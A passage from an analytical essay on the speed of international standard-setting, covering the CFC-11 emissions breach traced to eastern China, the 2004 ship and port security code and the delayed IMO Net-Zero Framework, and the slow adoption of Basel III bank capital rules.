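where *M* is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, Δ*M* is its change over the year and *τ* is its average lifetime. Take round numbers, with 5 million tonnes in the air and a lifetime of 50 years, so that 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 40,000 tonnes in a year, the world must have emitted 60,000. If it falls by only 25,000, emissions must have been 75,000. The concentration of CFC-11 was still going down throughout, and the evidence of a breach was that it went down too slowly.

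The actual rise in CFC emissions was about 15,000 tonnes a year, or 30 per cent, according to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFCs for decades, so some emissions were to be expected, but leaks alone could not explain an increase of this size.

Scientists then looked for the source. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* describes how monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over. These spikes grew after 2012, while stations outside Asia recorded nothing similar. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined these readings with computer models of how the gas moves through the air. They found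 that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, which was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the source of the rest because much of the world has no station close enough.

New production was the most likely explanation for the rise in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* notes that the region also emitted more carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, and more CFC-12, which can escape during CFC-11 production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, the campaign group that published *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers in 2018. Chinese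 authorities identified and closed some illegal plants.

By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the breach, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). So the excess lasted about six years, five before anyone published the evidence and roughly one after. Some of the illegal CFC-11 remains in building foam and will leak out over the coming decades.

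*Unfinished business* calls the detection quick, which is fair for the ozone layer because a few thousand tonnes a year harm it only gradually. The extra emissions from eastern China were less than 2 per cent of what the 33 European countries had consumed in 1989, although production must have been larger than emissions. Detection after five years would be far too late for a hazard that does its damage within months. The breach also showed that the reporting system alone could not verify the 2010 deadline. Nobody had reported the new production to UNEP, so an observer in 2014 who relied on official figures would have counted the phase-out as complete. The breach was detected from outside that system, which was possible because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample.

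The uses that the treaty permits remain a weakness. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs that factories making other chemicals produce growing amounts of unreported CFC, some as feedstock and some as waste.

### Whether the case proves that fast global agreement is possible

The standard objection is that ozone was an unusually easy problem. A few chemical companies in a few countries made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could regulate the producers and did not need to police the users. Substitutes were within reach. The United States, the most powerful country, also had a great deal to gain. As the figures are usually quoted, its government estimated that the Protocol would bring the country benefits worth more than a hundred times its costs, and that cutting CFCs would have paid off even if no other country did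 the same. The United States could therefore join the treaty without having to trust anyone else, whereas most calls for global agreement concern problems where a country that acts alone loses out.

However, the agreement itself helped to create some of these conditions, and the substitutes are the main example. Companies had looked for replacements in the 1970s but, by most accounts, largely stopped when regulation seemed unlikely. A replacement that cost more than CFCs had little market while CFCs were legal and plentiful. The Protocol made CFCs scarcer on a published schedule, so a company that built a plant for substitutes could expect customers. It then gained from a faster phase-out, much like the tanker owners who had already paid for double hulls.

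The dates fit this account. In 1987 governments were prepared to let developed countries go on using half their former amount of CFCs indefinitely, which suggests they did not think cheap replacements were ready for every use. In 1990 they agreed to stop completely, and in 1992 they brought the date forward by four years. But this order of events does not prove that the treaty caused the change. The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public in the same years, and American companies might have expected national rules even without a treaty. The replacements were also close chemical relatives of CFCs, which industry mostly had to test and produce in bulk rather than invent. A treaty can probably speed up testing and production much more reliably than it can bring about a discovery.

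The other conditions divide fairly clearly into those the treaty created and those that existed before negotiations. The Protocol and its Fund brought in the developing countries, and the duty to report 1986 figures produced the common baseline. The concentrated industry and the American interest were already present, and without them it is doubtful that countries would have agreed on a first text that they could later tighten.

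On time horizons, the claim therefore holds for the start of the process but not the end. Governments agreed a modest first step and made it binding within four years of the Vienna Convention. Even with a chokepoint, a powerful sponsor and a procedure that avoided ratification, developed countries took more than eight years after the Protocol to reach the end date for CFCs. Developing countries had 22 years.

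Part of the speed also came from choosing harmful substitutes. The most important early ones, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, and the Ozone Secretariat found that their use in developing countries was growing by 20 per cent a year as CFCs disappeared. Developed countries finished phasing out HCFCs in 2020, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment, and developing countries have until 2030, 43 years after the Protocol was signed.

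## The ship and port security code of 2004

The world's ports had eighteen months to adopt the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code (ISPS Code), compared with the 22 years developing countries had to give up CFCs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, for rules to protect ships and ports from terrorists. Governments adopted the code at a conference in London on 12 December 2002, after just over a year of work, according to Steamship Mutual's *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2002). The code took effect on 1 July 2004, less than three years after the attacks.

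### From a conference vote to a binding rule

Governments attached the code to the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), so they did not need a new treaty. Most seafaring countries had joined SOLAS long before. Australia had been a party since 1983, according to the Parliament of Australia. SOLAS allows tacit acceptance, so the conference could set every later date on the day it adopted the text.

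| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | The conference adopts the amendments |
| Until the end of 2003 | Any party may object |
| 1 January 2004 | The amendments count as accepted, unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, have objected |
| 1 July 2004 | The amendments become binding |

The code became binding on the planned day because too few governments objected to stop it. A parliament's failure to debate the code did not delay it, whereas under ordinary ratification the same inaction would have counted as a refusal. Shipowners knew the date from the start, but they could not be certain of it until the period for objections ended, six months before the deadline. That is presumably why the IMO called on governments and companies to begin early, a call recorded in Steamship Mutual's *IMO urges early implementation of maritime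 security measures* (2003).

The code covers passenger ships and cargo ships of more than 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, mobile offshore drilling units, and the port facilities that serve international shipping. RSIS's *The Challenge of Improving Maritime Security* (2004), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, sets out the requirements for each. A shipowner assesses the ship's vulnerabilities, writes a security plan, appoints one security officer on board and another in the company, and installs certain equipment. The flag state or a body acting for it approves the plan, checks the ship and issues an International Ship Security Certificate. A port operator also carries out an assessment, writes a plan and appoints an officer, and the national government approves the plan. Governments set one of three security levels, for normal, medium and high threat, and ships and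 ports take extra precautions when the level rises.

Most of what the code requires is paperwork, training and staffing, which a company can do without sending a ship to a yard. The tanker rules required equipment that owners fitted mostly as they replaced their fleets. The conference that adopted the code also allowed more time for equipment. According to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*, many cargo ships had until as late as the end of 2004 to install an automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's identity and position.

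### Plans, approvals and certificates

In the last weeks before the deadline, the IMO repeatedly asked governments about their progress. The replies included three kinds of count: plans submitted by owners and port operators, plans approved by governments, and certificates issued to ships after a further check. The table lists these separately, and a dash means that there is no figure.

| 2004 | Ships on the list | Ship plans submitted | Ship certificates issued | Port facilities on the list | Port plans submitted | Port plans approved |
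|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 20,722 | 57% | about 9% | 5,578 | – | 5% |
| 11 June | 21,347 | 77% | 23% | 6,114 | 33% | 11% |
| 25 June | – | – | 41% | – | – | 32% |
| 30 June | 22,539 | 86% | 53% | 7,974 | 59% | 53% |
| 1 July | – | – | 56% | – | – | 69% |
| September | – | – | 90% | over 9,000 | – | 90% |

The late May figures come from ICC (2004), the 11 June figures from MarineLink's *IMO Provides ISPS Code implementation Status* (2004), and the 25 June figures from MarineLink's *ISPS Code Update* (2004). The 30 June counts come from Gulf News (2004), and the IMO's statement of 1 July from MarineLink (2004). ICC's *IMB says security threats remain, despite new safety measures* (2004) reports the position in September.

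In its statement on 1 July, the IMO also said that more than 86 per cent of ships had approved plans. This is probably an error, because 86 per cent was the share of ships that had submitted plans by the day before. ICC then repeated the 86 per cent as the share of ships with certificates, and so reported a small improvement to 90 per cent by September. The actual share on 1 July was 56 per cent, so it rose by 34 points in under three months.

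The 69 per cent figure for ports may also be too high. It is sixteen percentage points above the share with approved plans a day earlier, and if the IMO confused submitted with approved plans for ships, it may have done so for ports. It is safest to say that between 53 and 69 per cent of the listed port facilities had an approved plan on the day.

Thirty-eight governments had reported by 11 June and 39 two weeks later, while ICC counted 109 countries that had to bring the code into force. According to MarineLink's *ISPS Update* (2004), the governments in the survey represented more than 80 per cent of world merchant tonnage, so the ship figures are fairly complete. The port figures are less complete, because a country with few registered ships can still have busy ports. Efthimios Mitropoulos, the IMO's Secretary-General, thought the true position was better than the survey suggested, because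 officials were approving plans instead of reporting on them. But the list of port facilities was still growing. If none of those added by September had an approved plan on 30 June, the share with approved plans on that day was 47 per cent instead of 53.

### The late surge

Between 11 and 30 June the number of ship certificates rose from 4,841 to 11,996, and the number of approved port plans from 654 to 4,260. Much of the increase came from clearing a backlog. By late May the owners of more than half the ships had submitted plans, but fewer than one ship in ten had a certificate, so much of the remaining work fell to governments and the bodies acting for them. Mitropoulos said that more ships would have had certificates without administrative bottlenecks. Some of the increase may also reflect governments catching up on their reporting.

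The surge proved at least one forecast wrong. From the figures for 11 June, MarineLink's report concluded that at least 66 per cent of port facilities in the reporting countries had little hope of complying on time, because their operators had not submitted a plan. That implied compliance of at most 34 per cent, but nineteen days later governments reported approvals for 53 per cent of a longer list of facilities. Progress three weeks before a deadline is a poor guide to final compliance when the missing step is an approval, which officials can speed up if they have to, though it would be a much better guide if the missing step were something slow, such as building a new ship.

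Ports lagged behind ships in complying with the code until the last few days before the deadline. One reason is that shipowners were used to surveys and certificates, and a ship without the new certificate faced immediate penalties. Ports could turn it away, and Gulf News reported that its owner risked losing insurance. A port suffers only if ships stop calling, and one with no nearby competitor may doubt that they will. Governments were also still working out which port facilities the code covered. Between late May and 30 June, the number of ships they listed grew by 9 per cent and the number of port facilities by 43 per cent.

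Compliance varied widely within each group. Industry bodies told the IMO that passenger ships and tankers had high rates of compliance, according to MarineLink's *ISPS Implementation* (2004). An attack on these ships could do particular harm, so the number of compliant ships may understate how much of the risk the code covered. Singapore's ports and ships met the deadline, and some of its container ships had certificates ten months early. No port in the Gulf had implemented the code by 1 July, and Dubai was still waiting for approval of its security assessment.

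### Enforcement by the next port

ICC warned in May that the IMO would blacklist countries that failed to comply, but the IMO can only monitor its rules, not enforce them. As with tanker equipment, enforcement depends on port state control. An inspector checks the ship's certificate and, if it is missing or there is good reason to doubt it, can inspect the ship, delay it, detain it or send it out of port. A country may refuse entry only if the ship is an immediate threat and the danger cannot be removed any other way. It must then pass the facts on to the next port.

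The security code goes further than the tanker rules because inspectors can also hold a ship's earlier port calls against it. According to IMO's March 2004 circular, *Implementation of SOLAS Chapter XI-2 and the ISPS Code to Port Facilities*, a ship that complies with the code may endanger its own standing by calling at a port without an approved plan, and may face control measures at later ports. Shipping lines therefore have a reason to avoid such ports.

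Suppose a container line earns $40,000 from a call at a port without a security plan, and the ship then sails to the United States. If a delay there costs $50,000 a day and American officials hold half of such ships for two days, the expected cost of delay is $50,000. That is more than the call earns, so the line should drop it. The figures are invented, but they show how officials can deter such calls without stopping every ship. The threat of delay puts pressure on ports whose ships go on to the United States to satisfy American officials, but it has little effect on ports whose ships sail only to neighbours that don't check.

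The US Coast Guard made that threat explicit. In late 2004 it was starting three years of visits to 135 countries to check whether their ports followed the code. According to RSIS, the Coast Guard warned that it could restrict the movements of ships arriving from ports that fell short, put armed escorts on them, delay their cargo or refuse them entry. It also threatened action against countries that would not admit its inspectors. The visits let the Coast Guard inspect a port itself instead of relying on a foreign government's approval of a plan. Because they began only after the deadline, some of the surge in June could have come from fear of the visits, but none of it from actual sanctions.

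### Paper compliance and missing regions

The pace of approval is itself a reason for doubt. Port operators had submitted 2,044 plans by 11 June, and governments had approved 4,260 by 30 June. At least 2,216 of the approved plans were therefore missing from the count of submissions nineteen days earlier. Some belonged to facilities that governments had been late to report, but many of the others must have gone from submission to approval in under three weeks.

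The IMO had warned of this in its March circular, which expressed "grave concern" that last-minute bottlenecks would lead governments to approve plans hastily, without verifying that they met the standard. In December the RSIS commentary described "a veneer of compliance", which it attributed to the lack of money and trained people in many poorer countries. This is the judgement of one informed observer, who gives no count of ports where the plan existed only on paper. It is consistent with the June figures, but they do not prove it.

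Missing certificates can also make adoption look lower than it is. Mitropoulos argued just before the deadline that crews and port staff were better prepared than the paperwork suggested, because companies had appointed officers and trained people while they waited for approval. He had an interest in saying so, but a shipowner who had a finished plan and a trained crew and was only waiting for official approval had arguably already adopted the standard.

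By September about 90 per cent of ships and port facilities had their documents, and many of the rest were in a few regions. Only half of the 30 African countries to which the code applied had reported approved plans. (ICC says these were ship plans, but RSIS says they were port plans.) Countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union were also well behind. The IMO responded with a programme to train instructors, who would then train others in their own countries.

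It is very hard to establish whether the code prevented any attacks, since terrorists had rarely attacked merchant ships before it. ICC's International Maritime Bureau looked at piracy instead and saw no dramatic fall after July 2004. RSIS reported somewhat fewer attacks in the first nine months of 2004 than in the same period of 2003, but pirates had killed 30 crew members, up from 20. Piracy is an imperfect test of a measure against terrorism, and a few months is too short a period to judge by. The code also did not cover part of the problem, because it exempts small vessels. In November 2004 attackers in the Malacca Strait kidnapped the captain and chief engineer of a Malaysian tug.

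### The Net-Zero Framework

Two decades later the IMO tried the same procedure on a much more expensive standard. The Net-Zero Framework would require ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping's greenhouse gas emissions, to use progressively cleaner fuel. The IMO measures the fuel's emissions in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, including those from producing it as well as burning it. The present average is 93.3 grams. Owners of ships that exceed the emission limits could buy credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund, which would reward ships using fuel at or below about 19 grams and help poorer countries with the transition.

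An IMO committee approved the draft in April 2025 as an amendment to MARPOL, the pollution treaty that also contains the tanker rules. Adoption was planned for October and required two-thirds of the parties voting, from the 108 that had accepted MARPOL's annex on air pollution. Parties would then have at least ten months to object, and another six months would pass before the rules became binding.

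The United States had asked for the security code, but it threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the shipping emissions rules, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). At the October meeting it also tried to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, under which two-thirds of the parties would have to agree in writing. According to the IMO's website, quoted in Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, most amendments that need explicit acceptance never enter into force.

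Of the 108 parties, 36 would have to object to stop the framework under tacit acceptance, or fewer if the objectors had half the world's tonnage. Under explicit acceptance, 72 would have to accept in writing before it could start, so 37 could block it by doing nothing. The text also contained fixed dates, including a first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028. If acceptance had been slow, some requirements might have begun before the rules were in force, as the shipowners' association BIMCO pointed out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

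Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and the meeting never voted on it. Brazil asked for a vote on adopting the framework, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and under the IMO's rules a procedural motion goes first. According to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*, 57 countries voted to adjourn and 49 voted against, while 21 abstained and eight did not attend. Adjournment needed only a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes, whereas adoption would have needed 71 if 106 parties had voted.

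Governments put off the vote on the Net-Zero Framework again in 2026. Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* counted 55 countries that spoke for the framework in the spring and 51 that spoke for reopening or weakening it. The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December, with the last day reserved for the adoption vote. On the first morning, it reassigned that day to ordinary negotiations, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

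Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline for a new text that came out of the December meeting. A single schedule of cuts would replace the original's two levels of target, at least at first, and companies could meet their obligations by investing in projects that might earn them a return. The outline does not specify the size of the cuts. If governments adopt a text in 2027, the rules could take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, with compliance starting in 2030. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that Arsenio Dominguez, the present Secretary-General, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks that the rules would need.

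### What the procedure could not do

Tacit acceptance still worked. In spring 2026, the same committee adopted limits on air pollution from ships in the Northeast Atlantic, which enter into force sixteen months later, on 1 September 2027, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). Governments had also meant to adopt those limits in October 2025, but the adjournment delayed them along with the framework. Few countries objected to the limits, so the committee adopted them at the next opportunity.

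Tacit acceptance saves time after governments have adopted a text, but it does not help get the text adopted and may even make adoption harder. A government can vote for a treaty it dislikes and never ratify it, but under tacit acceptance it will be bound unless it formally objects. If it objects and stays outside, its ships may still face inspection in the ports of countries that accepted. Opponents therefore have good reason to fight before the vote.

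The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* notes that opposing states could also overturn an adoption by objecting in writing if they have more than half of the tonnage. Panama and Liberia, which have two of the largest ship registers, were among the opponents in December 2026, according to an environmental campaigner quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026).

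The difference between 2002 and 2025 came partly from the standards themselves, as well as from the United States. A security plan costs little compared with a change of fuel, and every port could hire a security officer, while the cleaner fuels are scarce and expensive. The attacks of 2001 were also still recent in 2002, and the code did not create an international fund to collect money from shipowners.

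A better comparison is between April and October 2025, when governments considered the same framework. The United States stayed away from the April meeting, where the draft passed, then campaigned against the framework over the summer. In October, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, China and India voted for delay, and four earlier supporters, Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, abstained. This is fairly strong evidence that American opposition mattered, but it was not the only influence. Saudi Arabia also lobbied hard, and BIMCO thought support had been unimpressive even in April. A University College London assessment, published in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, called American and Saudi pressure central but found the full cause of the shift hard to determine.

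The United States has no veto at the IMO, and it needed at least 53 other countries to vote for the adjournment. Still, a large group of countries that wanted the framework failed twice to bring it to a vote. The security code became binding eighteen months after adoption, which is a fair guide for other standards if the work is mostly plans and training. The time before adoption is much harder to predict. The security code, sponsored by the United States, took a little over a year, whereas greenhouse gases from ships have been on the IMO's agenda since the late 1990s.

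## The Basel III bank capital rules

Bank regulators have no equivalent of tacit acceptance, because their international standards are not based on a treaty. The main standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions. According to the Basel Committee (2025), it has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It submits major decisions to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision, then relies on members to carry them out.

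Members have a reason to adopt the rules, because banks lend to one another across borders and a bank that fails in one country can do damage in others. An international bank generally answers only to its home country for its capital, so the other countries where it operates depend on that country's rules (Blundell, 2025, *Splintering Of The International Capital Framework*). Those countries could in principle shut the bank out, as ports do with ships that lack a security certificate, but regulators have seldom used that threat to enforce Basel III.

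### What the two packages require

Capital is mainly money from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Basel III sets a minimum for the ratio

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has lent $60 billion to home buyers and $40 billion to companies. If home loans are weighted at 35 per cent and company loans at 100 per cent, its risk-weighted assets are $61 billion. The bank must hold best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' equity, equal to at least 4.5 per cent of those assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent, according to a report by the rating agency Fitch summarised in Trend's *Fitch reveals Basel III rollout progress in Türkiye, Georgia, Kazakhstan* (2026). It needs 7 per cent of $61 billion, or about $4.3 billion. The largest banks need more.

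The first package, published in December 2010, raised the required capital ratio and tightened the definition of capital. It also limited how much a bank could borrow in total and introduced two liquidity rules. The liquidity coverage ratio requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The net stable funding ratio requires them to fund long-term loans with money that is unlikely to be withdrawn suddenly.

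The Committee issued the final package in December 2017 and finished its market risk rules in January 2019. The package mostly changes how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. Large banks could use their own models for this, and Blundell notes that these produced significant differences between banks. The final package restricts the models and adds an output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the regulators' standard method. If the models of the bank in the example give $35 billion instead of the standard method's $61 billion, the floor raises its risk-weighted assets to about $44 billion and the capital it needs from $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion.

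Other parts cover operational risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits or failed systems), market risk (losses on the bonds, shares and other assets a bank trades) and credit valuation adjustment, or CVA, risk (losses on derivatives when the other party's finances weaken).

The table gives the dates as histories of the two packages usually report them.

| | First package | Final package |
|---|---|---|
| Text published | December 2010 | December 2017, market risk January 2019 |
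| Original start date | 1 January 2013 | 1 January 2022 |
| Revised start date | Unchanged for capital | 1 January 2023 |
| Full effect | 1 January 2019 for capital; liquidity coverage moved from 2015 to 2019 | Moved from 2027 to 2028 |

In March 2020 the governors postponed the final package by one year, officially because of the pandemic.

### Adoption by year

By the usual account, 11 of the 27 jurisdictions had final rules for the first package's capital ratios by the January 2013 deadline. The United States and the EU countries started a year late, and all 27 jurisdictions had rules in force within about fifteen months of the deadline.

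Jurisdictions have adopted the final package much more slowly. The table shows when some of the larger ones started or plan to start applying it. The years for Canada, China and Japan are those usually given.

| Jurisdiction | Most of the final package | Market risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2023 | 2024 |
| China | 2024 | 2024 |
| Japan | 2024 | 2024 |
| European Union | 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
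| United Kingdom | Planned for 2027 | Planned for 2027, own models from 2028 |
| United States | No date | No date |

The final standards took effect in more than 40 per cent of the Committee's jurisdictions in the year to September 2025. That brought the share applying the new credit risk rules to around 80 per cent, so only about 40 per cent can have been applying them in September 2024, 21 months after the revised deadline. The share at the deadline was presumably lower.

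Much of that year's jump came from a single EU regulation. Eight of the 27 (30 per cent) are EU countries, and the regulation started in all of them on 1 January 2025.

The EU also accounts for most of an apparent contradiction in the September 2025 figures. In the table below, the shares for individual standards come from the Basel Committee's monitoring, and the last row comes from *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. The numbers of jurisdictions are approximate, converted from the percentages.

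| Part of the final package | Share in effect | Jurisdictions, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk, output floor | around 80% | 21 or 22 |
| CVA risk | nearly 70% | 18 |
| Market risk | nearly 40% | 10 |
| All of the standards | about one third | 9 |

A jurisdiction that lacks only the market risk rules counts towards the 80 per cent but not towards the one third. The eight EU countries were in this position, and they made up most of the eleven or twelve jurisdictions that had the credit risk rules but not the market risk rules. An official could truthfully report either figure as the state of adoption.

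Neither figure is weighted by size, so Luxembourg counts as much as the United States, which is home to about a quarter of the banks that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. Russia is still counted, although its entry dates from September 2021, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025). Türkiye and India had none of the revised rules in full effect, and seven jurisdictions had not drafted rules for at least one standard. Fitch expects Türkiye to start in 2027.

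In March 2026 the governors announced that about 75 per cent of members had implemented the standards "or will shortly implement" them, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). This figure is lower than the earlier 80 per cent, probably because it covers the whole package instead of its most widely adopted parts. It also combines rules in force with rules still to come, so it does not show how many jurisdictions had adopted the standards by then.

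*Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (riskcompliance.biz, 2024) reports that the governors expected about two thirds of members to have all or most of the standards in place by the end of 2024 and the rest to follow in 2025. That forecast was wrong, because by March 2026 about a quarter of members had still not done so and were not expected to "shortly". The governors did not set a new deadline and asked for adoption "as soon as possible". In August 2026 the Basel Committee website still gave the September 2025 figures as its latest count.

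### Published monitoring and peer review

The Committee can publicise when members adopt standards late or deviate from them, but it cannot fine a member or overrule its parliament. Its online dashboard uses colours to show each jurisdiction's progress on each standard and links to the national rules.

In a peer review, experts from other member countries then compare those rules with the Basel text clause by clause, judge how much each difference matters, and publish a report with one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. In December 2025 the United Kingdom received the second-highest grade, "largely compliant", for its net stable funding ratio rules and its limits on lending to a single borrower, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

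Reviewers had found 98 flaws in national versions of the earlier rules, 32 of them material, and regulators had dealt with most of them, according to another Risk.net article, *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*. Some countries were slow. Publicity evidently prompts regulators to act, at least when they can fix a flaw by redrafting a clause that nobody at home will oppose changing.

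Peer review worked less well when a member wanted to keep a difference. In 2014 reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because EU law exempted many derivatives with corporate clients from the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge. By most accounts the EU kept the exemption, including in its version of the final package. The reviewers had no sanction beyond publishing their finding, which they had already done.

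Peer review is also slow, and a country that delays its rules delays their review. The round on risk-based capital ran from 2012 to 2016, and the round on stable funding and large loans from 2018 to 2025. The Committee began reviewing the leverage ratio and the final package in 2025 and expects to publish the last reports in the second quarter of 2030, more than seven years after the revised deadline.

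A good grade does not guarantee that banks are safe. BIS's *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026), a press release from the bank that hosts the Basel Committee, reports stable capital ratios at large international banks in the first half of 2025. By the usual account, these banks hold far more capital than they did before 2008, and they came through the pandemic without a wave of failures, though governments and central banks supported the whole economy at the time. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and still collapsed in March 2023 when customers withdrew their money. Higher capital probably makes failures rarer, but the size of the effect is hard to measure because crises on the scale of 2008 are rare anyway.

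### Two attempts in the United States

American regulators first proposed their version of the final package in July 2023. It went further than the Basel text and covered banks with $100 billion or more in assets. The Federal Reserve estimated that it would raise the affected banks' requirements by 16 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

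Banks and their allies put up billboards against the proposal, and opponents warned that it would hurt first-time and low-income home buyers. ISDA's *Maintaining Focus On Basel III Endgame Recalibration* (2026) argues, for the derivatives industry, that the increase in capital requirements for trading was disproportionate and would have forced banks to reconsider some businesses. Opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors defeated the proposal, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). In 2024 regulators outlined a softer version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9 per cent, but they did not complete it either.

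US banking agencies tried again on 19 March 2026, proposing a package that would be compulsory mainly for banks with at least $700 billion in assets or a lot of business abroad. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presents it as a modernisation that would bring activities such as mortgage lending back to regulated banks, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*.

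Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026), an accounting firm's comparison of the American, British and EU rules, gives the expected effect of the American proposal on the largest banks' requirements for best-quality capital. The Basel part would raise them by 1.4 per cent, but changes to the surcharge for systemically important banks and to stress tests would more than offset this, and the total would fall by 4.8 per cent. The United States could therefore adopt the final Basel package and still require less capital than before. The proposal also omits the output floor, but this matters little because it would abolish most of the models the floor is meant to restrain.

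The US Basel III proposal had no start date, whereas shipowners preparing for the security code had a date to plan around. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) report in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that banks' risk teams would struggle to get money and staff without a start date.

On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that banks still want changes, including to the treatment of credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. Banks now hold no capital against these lines, and the proposal would count 10 per cent of the unused amount. Banks argue that this would make them lend less, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis.

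Critics on the other side think the regulators have listened to banks too much. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, has sued, alleging that Bowman met secretly with the heads of large banks to shape the proposal. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

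### Waiting for the Americans

The EU applied most of the final package from January 2025 but postponed the market risk rules by a year, then by another year to January 2027. It said the delays were needed to keep competition fair between its banks and foreign ones. In November 2025 the European Commission consulted on relief lasting up to three years in areas where other countries had departed from the Basel text. The British government and bank regulator decided in January 2025 to delay the UK start from 2026 to 2027 because they did not know what the United States would do. They shortened the transition so that the rules would still apply in full by January 2030.

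A regulator in this position weighs safer banks against lost business. In simple terms, it adopts when

*B* > (1 − *s*) × *L*

where *B* is the benefit of safer banks to its own country, *L* is the business its banks would lose if no rival country adopted the rule, and *s* is the share of rivals' business already under the rule. With invented numbers, let *B* be 4 and *L* be 10 for trading in bonds and derivatives. The regulator then adopts once *s* passes 60 per cent. If American banks do half of the rival trading, *s* cannot pass 50 per cent without them, and every regulator with these numbers waits, even though all of them would adopt if the others did.

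For home loans, *L* might be only 1, since a family in Lyon is unlikely to borrow from a bank in New York just because that bank faces looser capital rules. The regulator can then adopt the rules alone. This fits the EU's decision to go ahead with the rules on credit risk but hold back on those for trading, where business moves across borders most easily.

A shared deadline lets countries move together, but it works only if each regulator believes that the others will meet it. Early movers also have less power in banking than in shipping, because a country that raises capital requirements first puts the cost on its own banks. Canada adopted the rules early and, by most accounts, later stopped raising its output floor towards 72.5 per cent because other countries were behind.

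Waiting for other countries explains only part of the delay. The EU was already two years late with the whole package in January 2025, and it added two more years for market risk while it waited for others to apply comparable rules. The United Kingdom will be four years late if it starts in 2027, and it attributed the last of those years to uncertainty about what the United States would do. Waiting cannot explain why the United States itself was late, since the others were waiting for it.

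### Why the first package went faster

Governments agreed the first package two years after the worst of the financial crisis and the final one nine years after it. The net stable funding ratio helps test whether the time since the crisis affected adoption, because it belongs to the first package but the Committee finished its text only in 2014. By the usual account, the United States and the EU both missed its 2018 deadline and applied it in 2021. So even within the first package, they were slower to adopt the part that the Committee finished later, though this may also be because it was a new kind of rule.

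The bank failures of 2023 did not return adoption to its earlier speed. Silicon Valley Bank and two other sizeable American banks failed that spring, and regulators published their first proposal in July, but it was still defeated. The failures did much less damage than the crisis of 2008, and a crisis of that size might have got the proposal through.

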